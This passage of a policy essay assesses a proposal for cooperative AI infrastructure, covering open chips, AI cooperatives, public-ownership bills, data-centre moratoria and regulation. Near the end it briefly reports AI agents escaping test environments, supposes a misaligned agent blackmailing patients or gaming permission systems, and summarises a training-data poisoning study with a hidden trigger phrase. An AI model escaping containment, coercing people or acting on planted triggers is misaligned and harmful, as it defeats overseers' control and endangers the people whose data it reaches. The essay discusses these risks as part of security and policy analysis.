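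| Manufacturing rules | How small and how close together the parts can be | SkyWater's 130-nanometre kit | Roughly the technology of 2001 |
| Factory | Who makes the chip | None | Commercial factories only |

An instruction set assigns a pattern of bits to each operation. In RISC-V, the 32 bits 0000000 00010 00001 000 00011 0110011 make the processor add the numbers in slots 1 and 2 and put the result in slot 3. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began developing RISC-V in 2010. Anyone may build a processor that uses it without buying a licence, whereas Intel and AMD control the instruction set that most servers use, and Arm charges for its own.

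Software compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on a chip that uses another, so a customer who picks a closed instruction set has few suppliers to choose from. Wasson (2026), in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership*, argues that carmakers should choose RISC-V so that they can change suppliers and keep their software. His company, MIPS, sells RISC-V processor designs, so he has a commercial interest, but the argument is still a good one for a public system that has to last for decades.

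An open instruction set doesn't make the rest of the chip open. Nvidia keeps its chip designs secret, yet it expected to ship about a billion RISC-V processors in 2024 as small controllers inside those chips.

RISC-V is also behind in data centres. In *Credibility Is the Barrier to Entry in Silicon*, Cole (2026) interviewed a founder of Fiora5, a European start-up that licenses RISC-V designs and is ignoring data centres for now. Cole thinks closed systems "still have the edge", mainly because Arm's software and tools are more mature. NextSilicon is preparing 128-core RISC-V server processors for AI and scientific computing, but it doesn't plan to start mass production until early 2028, according to ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026).

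The most successful open circuit design is OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC announced in 2019. It is a "root of trust", a small chip that checks the first software a computer loads. When the computer starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of that software and compares it with one signed by its maker. The main processor starts only if the two match. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips in 2025. OpenTitan's processor runs at about 100 MHz, which is fast enough to check signatures but only about a thirtieth of the speed of a server processor.

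General-purpose designs are less advanced. Slice-1 is a completely open 64-bit design that can run Linux, and its developer expects it to reach 500 MHz on a 45-nanometre process, according to Halfacree's *Fursoy's Slice-1 Is a Fully-Open 64-bit RISC-V Chip Design*. In 2007, Intel was already selling 3,000 MHz processors made at 45 nanometres.

### Manufacturing rules and the end of Efabless

A designer still has to turn a circuit into shapes that a particular factory can make. The factory's process design kit lists the layout rules, such as the minimum width and spacing of wires, and describes how the factory's transistors behave. Factories usually share these kits only under confidentiality agreements, so designers can't publish their finished layouts even if they want to.

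In 2020 Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater published a kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries followed with a 180-nanometre kit, and the German research institute IHP with one at 130 nanometres. These processes are old. Intel used a 130-nanometre process for its 2002 Pentium 4, which had about 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors. At the Pentium's density, that many would cover about 0.2 square metres, the area of three of the largest standard silicon wafers, and would run far slower and use far more power than the H100.

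The open kits are more useful for teaching, sensors and small security chips. Efabless, a US company, made these chips affordable by putting dozens of customers' designs on one wafer and splitting the cost between them. Google sponsored free runs, and paying customers could get a batch of chips for about $10,000. Efabless ran out of money and closed abruptly in March 2025, leaving customers waiting for unfinished chips. Other organisations have since restarted shared runs, which was possible partly because the kits were public and didn't disappear with the company. That is a good argument for openness, but the closure also shows that manufacturing still needs funding when the kits are public.

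A cooperative would almost certainly still buy its chips from an outside manufacturer. A leading-edge chip plant costs more than $20 billion, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

### Why a published design isn't enough

Clark's separation of powers needs trustworthy chips because a trusted execution environment is the only practical way to achieve it for large models. A hospital that uses one relies on a report signed by the chip. But the manufacturer designed the circuits that produce the report and installed the signing key, and the hospital normally can't examine either.

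With an open design, the hospital could hire experts to look for mistakes and back doors. Berkeley researchers have built Keystone, an open trusted execution environment for RISC-V, so this is possible in principle. But someone could still change the chip between the published design and the finished product.

In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan added a back door to an open-source processor called OR1200. It used a tiny capacitor that stores a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away, but an attacker can run an unusual sequence of instructions that switches the wire often enough to fill the capacitor. The capacitor then flips a bit that gives the attacker's program control of the machine. The team had the chip made, and the attack worked. OR1200's published design would not have shown the back door, and ordinary tests would be very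 unlikely to trigger it.

Inspectors can grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips made at 28 to 90 nanometres. They found 37 of 40 changes, and the three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip. The comparison requires the full layout, so open manufacturing kits matter for security even when they are too old for AI.

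This inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. Suppose a university buys 10,000 chips and 500 have a back door. Inspecting 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip. If only ten have a back door, the chance falls to about 6%. A supplier who knew which ten chips would go into the data sanctuary could tamper with just those. The university should therefore buy from ordinary stock and choose at random which chips to inspect and which to use.

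It could also avoid relying on any one manufacturer by splitting the records into random shares, as the three hospitals did with their case counts, and putting each share on a different maker's chips. One bad chip would then hold only meaningless numbers. This would work for totals and averages, but it would be too slow for a large language model, where the data's owners would still have to trust the manufacturer.

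### An AI start-up with a vote for every member

Clark's "cooperative infrastructure" could mean many things, but at least one cooperative, the Inference Cooperative, already sells AI to its members. Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, registered its web address in late September 2026. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) says he had a basic imitation of ChatGPT, built from existing open-source tools, running within a day or two.

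The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required a change once the cooperative had 50 members, which took about a month. Members can now adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. Legally, the cooperative is a project of Metagov, a non-profit that he helps lead.

Dues at the Inference Cooperative start at $5 a month, and every member gets $15 of credit whatever they pay, according to its website. A member who pays $5 and uses the full credit therefore gets $10 from members who pay more or use less. The cooperative expects to change this arrangement as usage grows. Members can choose models that run on renewable power, or in sealed hardware that hides their messages from the cooperative.

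Schneider argues that inference suits cooperatives because its cost is proportional to use. A cooperative with fifty members can pay for fifty people's use and buy more as others join. To train its own model, it would have to raise millions of dollars before members could use it.

This is true only while the cooperative rents. Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $300,000, lasts four years, and costs another $45,000 a year for power, space and repairs. Owning it costs $120,000 a year, however little anyone uses it. If a similar server rents for $20 an hour, buying is cheaper only if the cooperative needs it for more than 6,000 hours a year, or about 68% of the time. A group of fifty people should rent if most of them sleep at night, because the server would sit idle for too many hours.

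Renting a server leaves its owner in control of prices and access. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack". They want workers, communities and public institutions to own every layer of the infrastructure. Schneider took Scholz's course while starting the cooperative, and its members seem to be moving toward ownership. On 25 November they approved a working group whose tasks include maintaining computers the cooperative owns, according to the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. But members must approve any change, and the group will go dormant if they can't agree on one.

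### A version for universities

In June 2026, Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposed a much bigger project, a cooperative owned by universities. It would rent servers at first and buy its own data centres once it could predict demand. Each university would decide which models to offer and whether, for example, a chatbot should explain a proof step by step or simply write it.

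He thought the cost per user could match the universities' existing deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but said he couldn't fully vouch for the financial models, which AI tools had generated. A rough calculation suggests he may be right. At $2.50 an hour, the $13 million that Cal State pays OpenAI each year would rent about 590 AI chips around the clock, or one for every 900 people the contract covers. One chip can answer many requests at once, so that would probably be enough for ordinary chat, though the university would also have to pay for software and support staff.

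Small scale is expensive by comparison. The Inference Cooperative's $15 monthly credit comes to $180 a year, more than three times what Cal State pays OpenAI for each active account. The cooperative's members presumably use AI more than the average student does, but the difference is still a reason to question the "affordability" in Clark's title.

Schneider also acknowledges that a university cooperative might be liable when a chatbot gives harmful advice. As one remedy, he considers requiring permission for each type of use, which resembles a computational warrant for the model instead of the data. He also suggests that the cooperative could earn money by giving approved researchers anonymised records of users' conversations. This fits Clark's plan less well, since it would bring back some of the risks of the ChatGPT logs.

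### Copies in five places

The Technology Freedom Cooperative owns its computers outright. Five human-rights and justice groups launched it in August 2026, including the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which uses statistics to document killings by states and armed groups. The cooperative stores encrypted copies of its members' evidence in the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Mexico and Europe, according to HRDAG's *The Technology Freedom Cooperative*.

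The groups fear that an American technology company could cut them off under political pressure. HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) cites reports that Microsoft revoked the account of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft has said that it never stopped serving the court itself. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that Americans face the same danger as foreigners, because the large technology companies would disconnect anyone who displeased President Trump. Doctorow's *Post-American compute for a post-American Internet* (2026) says that the cooperative's system also replaces commercial email and document-sharing services.

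Members compute a fingerprint of each file and put it in the Bitcoin blockchain to show that nobody has altered the evidence. If anyone later changes a single letter, the fingerprint won't match. They also run AI models on their own machines. HRDAG uses AI to pull names, dates and types of incident from millions of pages of California police records, and people check the results. Because the cooperative keeps its own copy of each model, researchers can repeat an analysis years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

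Keeping copies in several countries protects evidence better against destruction than against disclosure. A Canadian copy would survive if the FBI seized a server in Chicago, but an American court could still order an organisation in San Francisco to decrypt its files. A copy in Puerto Rico would add little legal protection because the island is under US federal law.

The cooperative also breaks Clark's separation of powers, since its members both hold the data and compute on it. They rely on trust built over years of working together. They keep the group small and encourage others to copy the model instead of joining. This model may well be safer than one enormous sanctuary, but it wouldn't work for patients and hospitals that have never met.

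Running its own models is also expensive for HRDAG and takes a lot of staff time, according to its *The Technology Freedom Cooperative Offers Civil Society New Independence from Big Tech* (2026). A MacArthur Foundation grant paid for much of the hardware but only part of the staff time, according to HRDAG's *Building the Technology Freedom Cooperative*. Some cooperatives could avoid buying hardware by pooling computers their members already own. The social-media developer Graze is trying this with a project called co/core, but warns people not to trust it with confidential work.

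### Switzerland trains its own model

Both cooperatives run models whose developers let anyone download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best such model scored three points below the leading closed model on a broad index of ability, at 60% of the price. A cooperative could therefore offer nearly current AI without training its own model. But Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable releases disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A cooperative that uses one can't tell whose work it was trained on and can't make the developer release the next version.

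Switzerland has dealt with both problems by funding its own model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its code and details of its training data along with the model, and trained it without data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. In the developers' own tests, the larger, 70-billion-parameter version did about as well as a model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier.

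The public sector supplied most of the resources. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), and the board that oversees the two universities also helped fund the project. The main training run took about three months on a machine shared with other scientists. According to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, the wider Swiss AI Initiative gets over 20 million GPU hours a year. That is equivalent to about 2,300 chips running constantly. The partners released version 1.5 in July 2026 and plan regular updates over the coming years (CSCS (2026)).

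Serving the model takes much less computing power. For the launch, a non-profit called Public AI set aside 115,000 GPU hours across 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That is equivalent to about 13 chips running for a year. Public AI lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners, so the public alternative still relies partly on companies it is meant to offer independence from.

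At the $2.50 an hour used above, Apertus's 10 million GPU hours would cost about $25 million. In October 2026 Fortune put the year's capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or roughly $23,000 a second, although some of it pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. At that rate, the four companies spend $25 million in about 18 minutes. If 50 members of the Inference Cooperative each pay $15 a month, their dues come to $9,000 a year, which is less than the four companies spend in half a second.

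A hospital doesn't need a $740 billion company to summarise its records, and a model a few months behind the best may be good enough. But a public system with Switzerland's budget couldn't keep up with companies that size in training the most advanced models. It could give people an alternative for everyday AI, which would give them more bargaining power over price and privacy.

### What rural electric cooperatives had

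American farmers once faced a similar gap. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Private companies said long lines to scattered customers wouldn't be profitable. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for the lines, and farmers formed cooperatives to borrow it. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had power. Some 900 electric cooperatives still serve about 42 million people. In a white paper, lesaker uses this history to argue for AI cooperatives in rural South Carolina.

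Cheap, long-term credit made power lines affordable. Suppose a mile of line cost $1,000 and served three farms. A bank loan at 6% over ten years would have cost each farm about $45 a year, while a government loan at 3% over 25 years would have cost about $19. The agency also taught farmers how to run a utility and supplied standard designs, which helped cut the cost of a mile of line from as much as $2,000 to under $1,000. Federal law gave cooperatives priority for power from government dams, so many could buy cheap electricity without building a power station. Cooperatives could similarly distribute what a publicly funded model like Apertus produces.

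Credit would do less for computers, because they wear out or become obsolete quickly. Halving the interest rate from 6% to 3% cuts the yearly payment on a 25-year loan by 27%. On a four-year loan for a server, it cuts the payment by only 7%, because most of each payment repays the price of the server.

Farmers also had no other supplier, so once a cooperative had built its line, nearly every household along it became a customer for decades. A user of an AI cooperative can switch to a free chatbot in a minute, and may do so whenever a better model comes out. The comparison works better for hospitals or courts that can't legally send their records to an ordinary chatbot.

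Ownership also doesn't guarantee that people take part in decisions. A 2016 study by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance found that more than 70% of the electric cooperatives it examined had member turnout below 10% in board elections. The Inference Cooperative's early members volunteer code and join video calls, but a cooperative with a million members would probably struggle to keep that up.

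Public loans would help most with the long-lived parts of a data centre, such as the building, the cooling and the power connection. For the chips, it would help more if universities and hospitals committed to buying a fixed amount of computing each year, since a cooperative's main risk is that a $300,000 server sits idle.

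## How does the plan differ from other proposals for democratic control of AI?

Universities and cooperatives that run their own computers could avoid depending on the largest AI companies but would have little say over what those companies do. Other proposals would act on the companies directly, and Clark rejects most of them in two short paragraphs of Isolarii's memo.

He is right to reject the weakest proposals. He writes that no moral appeal from the Vatican will solve the problem, and such appeals have been easy for companies to accept. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, but it carries no penalties. He also dismisses a boycott of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir sells mainly to governments and large businesses, so most people have nothing to boycott.

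Public ownership, data centre moratoria and regulation are more serious rivals to Clark's plan because each would control something the plan does not. The table shows how all three would apply to two cases.

| Proposal | What it governs | A company wants to train on a hospital's records | A finished model breaks into a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's plan | Data going in | Patients can refuse or set terms | No power over the model, though protected records are harder to steal |
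| Sanders's bill | Ownership | No new right to refuse | Public directors can push to withdraw the model |
| Altman's offer | Ownership | No new right to refuse | The public is a small shareholder |
| Moratoria | Sites and electricity | No effect | No effect on existing data centres |
| Privacy and conduct laws | Companies' behaviour | The law can forbid it | Depends on the law |
| EU AI Act | Models | Separate privacy law applies | Regulators can investigate, fine the developer or restrict the model |

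### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. He starts from much the same complaint as Clark. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource made from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, which a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen". But Sanders would respond by taking half of the companies:

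1. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the computers in them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.
2. Each company has 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else it does.
3. The AI business then issues new shares to the Treasury until the government owns half. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000, and a founder's 30% would shrink to 15%. The company must also match any shares it issues later, including those it gives to staff.
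4. A commission of seven people votes the public's shares and puts its own representatives on the board. The president appoints the commissioners from lists that the leaders of the Senate and House draw up, with at most four from one party.
5. Congress can pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, in cheques or through services such as health care and housing.

A statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 each for 340 million people. The bill protects the public's votes by barring payouts that require the sale of shares, but this would make the cash harder to raise, because fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends. If the AI companies paid out 1% of their value a year,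 the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

Even so, a public stake would do things that a right over data can't. A warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot may have no data that anyone wants to buy, but she would get the same cheque as everyone else. The public would also share in profits from data the companies already hold. A novel can't easily be removed from a model trained on it, but with half the shares, the public would receive half of any dividends the company paid from the model's profits.

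The commission could also influence the models directly, for example by opposing the release of one that testers found dangerous. With exactly half the votes, it could usually block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. Its directors could legally put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

But nothing in the bill would let patients keep their records out of a model. One of the seven commissioners must have experience in privacy, but privacy isn't among the commission's five goals, which are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

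The bill might still produce some of Clark's separation of powers as a side effect. If regulators decided that Gmail wasn't an AI business, Google would have to put its AI models and Gmail in separate companies, with no shared directors or joint ventures. The AI company could then get people's emails only by making a deal with the Gmail company, and the people who wrote the emails would have no part in that deal.

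The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, objects that the bill would override the board or shareholder votes companies normally need to issue shares. Investors would almost certainly sue, arguing that the government was taking their property without compensation.

### Altman's 5%

Sam Altman's offer is much smaller and less definite. In 2025 he offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI. According to Semafor, he imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents from the state's oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the businesses that use AI and could pay the returns to every citizen. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

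By July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) had reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares and wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. Such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware valued the stake at about $42.6 billion and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. The stake would be worth about $125 per American, and a 5% payout would give each person about $6 a year.

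Altman's idea, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, is far more generous. It would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, the public would own 1 − 1/1.025<sup>*n*</sup> of each company after *n* years. Its stake would exceed 5% in the third year and reach about half, the share Sanders wants immediately, after 28 years.

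Gardels makes a good case for a fund of this kind. If machines replace workers, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares. A voluntary gift would also avoid a long court fight. The government already has one successful stake, the 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel that it took in August 2025. Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026.

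But at the time of the offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by holding back a profitable model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Tech Policy Press dismissed OpenAI's April paper as "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals".

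Altman does not present shares as a substitute for regulation. In his July article in the *Financial Times*, he wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

### Why Clark prefers control to a cheque

Clark objects that shareholders would "profit, marginally, from the expropriation of one's own intellect". He doesn't develop the point in the introduction, but a good argument for it is that people who live partly on AI companies' profits have a reason to let those companies take more.

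Suppose Congress considered a ban on training AI on children's school records, and the ban would cut the value of Sanders's fund by 2%. Every American would lose about $20 a year. Voters might well support the ban anyway, but the fund would give them a financial reason to oppose it.

A public shareholding also combines everyone's wishes into one vote. Seven commissioners would decide for 340 million people, whereas under Clark's plan one patient could allow cancer research on her records and her neighbour could refuse. Payments can also fall for reasons unrelated to the people who receive them. The bill's findings list Alaska's payments to each resident, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

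Clark's contempt for payouts is still a little odd, because his own market would pay people small sums for the use of their information. His market would also let them refuse before the information is used. That matters a great deal for a medical record that no company has seen, but a novelist whose book every AI company has already copied would probably do better with the shares.

### The right to opacity

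Clark's preference for control may also come from Édouard Glissant, whose idea of opacity seems to lie behind the title of the memo's conclusion.

Glissant, who was born in Martinique under French rule, set out a "right to opacity" in *Poetics of Relation* (1990). He argued that Western thought makes transparency a condition of acceptance: understanding someone means measuring them on a scale that allows comparison with others and perhaps judgment. The French word for "understand", *comprendre*, contains the word for "take", and Glissant described this taking as "a gesture of enclosure if not appropriation". Clark uses both "enclosure" and "appropriation" in his diagnosis of the data economy.

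Glissant thought people could work together without fully understanding one another, and wrote that to build with someone "it is not necessary for me to grasp him". Similarly, the three hospitals added up their cases without showing one another their numbers. A dividend doesn't give people this protection, because the company that pays it can still read everything.

Cryptography protects secrecy better than it protects opacity, however. An insurer could run an approved program on encrypted medical records and receive only a risk score for each customer. It would have read nobody's file, but it would still have placed every customer on the sort of scale Glissant objected to. Customers could refuse permission, but they wouldn't be very free to if refusing meant a higher premium. To protect opacity in Glissant's sense, Clark would have to rule out some uses even when people agree to them.

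### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters have also decided where AI companies can build. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026, and all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and three other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and four others banned all data centres.

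Voters worry about water, electricity bills, noise and land. In Texas they also objected to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost $3.3 billion, according to a projection cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed who got billions while their schools closed.

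Clark is right that a moratorium doesn't change who controls data. A town that turns away a data centre gets no say over what happens in the one built elsewhere. But moratoria do limit developers' access to buildings and electricity, which his plan can't do. Developers need both even when they make a model better at programming or mathematics without buying new data.

The main weakness of local bans is that companies can move. Monterey Park, California, passed the first voter-approved ban in June, with support from about 86% of voters, according to CoStar. Within days, some builders were changing their investment strategies. Ohio's votes also don't close the more than 200 data centres already running there. A statewide pause is harder to avoid, but also harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved one, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState.

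Some of these limits would hardly affect Clark's own plan. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 25 megawatts would power nearly 18,000 of them. The 590 or so chips that might serve all of Cal State would need less than one megawatt, so a university could build its own system in Conneaut, though not in Piqua.

### Rules for companies

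Marwick asked scholars and policy experts what technology laws they wanted after the midterms. Many put a comprehensive federal privacy law first, because 24 states now have their own laws, which leaves some Americans with more rights than others. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba also wants to amend the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may do with personal data. Her changes would stop agencies from freely sharing records with one another or buying data to get around the law, and would create an independent watchdog.

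These laws would enforce an idea close to Clark's warrants, that an organisation should use information only for the purpose people gave it for. In 2025 the Social Security Administration and the tax authorities began sharing immigrants' data with immigration enforcement. A law could ban such sharing without new cryptography, and it would protect people even if they didn't know about computational warrants.

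Clark's market also needs such a law, because nobody will pay for permission to use a person's location history if a broker can legally sell a copy without asking. Marwick wants to require companies to give researchers access to data, and Clark's warrants could help in return, because they would be a safer way to provide that access than handing over files.

In *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026), who ran the White House's National AI Office, argues that communications companies once had public duties at every layer, from networks to content, and that digital companies have almost none. Telephone companies, for example, had to serve all customers on fair terms. A similar duty for AI might stop a company that sells both computing power and its own models from shutting out rival developers. Clark's rule wouldn't prevent that, because a company can control computing power without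 holding anyone's data.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Kornbluh cites, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, wants an AI regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Rules for models

The European Union already regulates models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce its risks, and restrict its availability on the European market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the same figure as in Sanders's bill. Their developers must test them for serious risks and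 report serious incidents.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't let the state recall a model. A draft federal bill is circulating in the House of Representatives. Its section on governing the most advanced models defines catastrophic risk and the independent organisations that would verify developers' work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

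Even Europe's powers may not cover every AI incident. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments. The companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

### What inputs can't control

Clark's plan would have given nobody the power to investigate those agents if the companies had permission to use the training data. A model's behaviour depends on whose data it learned from, but also on how its developer trains it, what tools it has and how well the test environment contains it.

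Clark's best reply is that data is the "attack surface" for misaligned AI, and he has a point. An agent that breaks into a hospital's server today may find millions of readable records, which it could use to blackmail patients or impersonate doctors. If the hospital had split the records into random shares on separate machines, breaking into one machine would not be enough to read them. An agent with permission for a single calculation can also do less harm than one with a password to the whole database.

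Attackers can also use training data to sabotage a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents in the training data could make even a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish when a hidden trigger phrase appeared. Developers could more easily keep out such documents if they knew where all their data came from, and Clark wants his market to validate data.

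But if the documents are encrypted, the developer can't read them to look for malicious text, so someone else would have to check them first. An agent could also attack the permission system itself, for example by stealing the keys or by submitting a thousand harmless-looking requests under different names and combining the answers. And many attacks don't need secret data, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, which can harm patients.

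Leaving models out of the plan is defensible, because a government with the power to hold back dangerous models could also use it against a company that has annoyed the president, or to let a company it partly owns release its models first. Clark's plan would spread power among patients, hospitals and universities, none of which could censor a model. That approach is sensible if other laws deal with dangerous models. California's law is a start, but Congress hasn't passed a federal one, so Clark's plan would need something like the House draft alongside it.

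### Who could enact it?

Clark compares the change he wants to the Reformation, which survived largely where princes and city councils adopted it, but in his introduction he names no legislature or agency that should adopt his plan. In the author's note, he puts his hopes in universities and "the generation now filling them", whose protests he says have shaken governments from Kathmandu to Belgrade. Students could press a university to change its contracts, but a few parts of the plan need a law.

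Congress could do the most. It could forbid companies from using personal records without permission, adapt HIPAA and FERPA to warrants, and exempt data unions from antitrust law. But President Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, Marwick notes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Clark's plan doesn't have a bill, and even Sanders, a famous senator, has made little progress with his. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when it went to the Finance Committee. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

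States are more promising, since they already run public universities and can set rules for the records that their own agencies, schools and hospitals hold. But they can't do much for authors, because federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights.

In 23 states, by MultiState's count, citizens can also put a law on the ballot themselves. California's privacy law began this way. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures for a vote, and legislators passed a privacy act in exchange for him withdrawing the measure. Two years later he put a stronger version on the ballot, and 56% of voters approved it.

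Campaigning against a noisy data center nearby is easier than campaigning for secure multiparty computation, but a ballot measure wouldn't have to mention the mathematics. It could forbid companies to train AI on residents' medical or school records without permission for that specific use. Such a rule would give companies a reason to ask for warrants, which good software alone can't do.

University systems could act without waiting for a vote. Their governing boards could permit specific uses in the next contract with an AI company and reserve the right to audit those uses. They could also open a small sanctuary for data from research participants who had agreed to it. Volunteers could write the software and publish common standards, but companies could ignore the standards, as crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

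A single state could combine these routes. Its university could start with research data, its health department could pay for the first studies, and its voters or legislators could then require everyone else to get permission. If the system worked, other states could copy it, as many did with California's privacy law.
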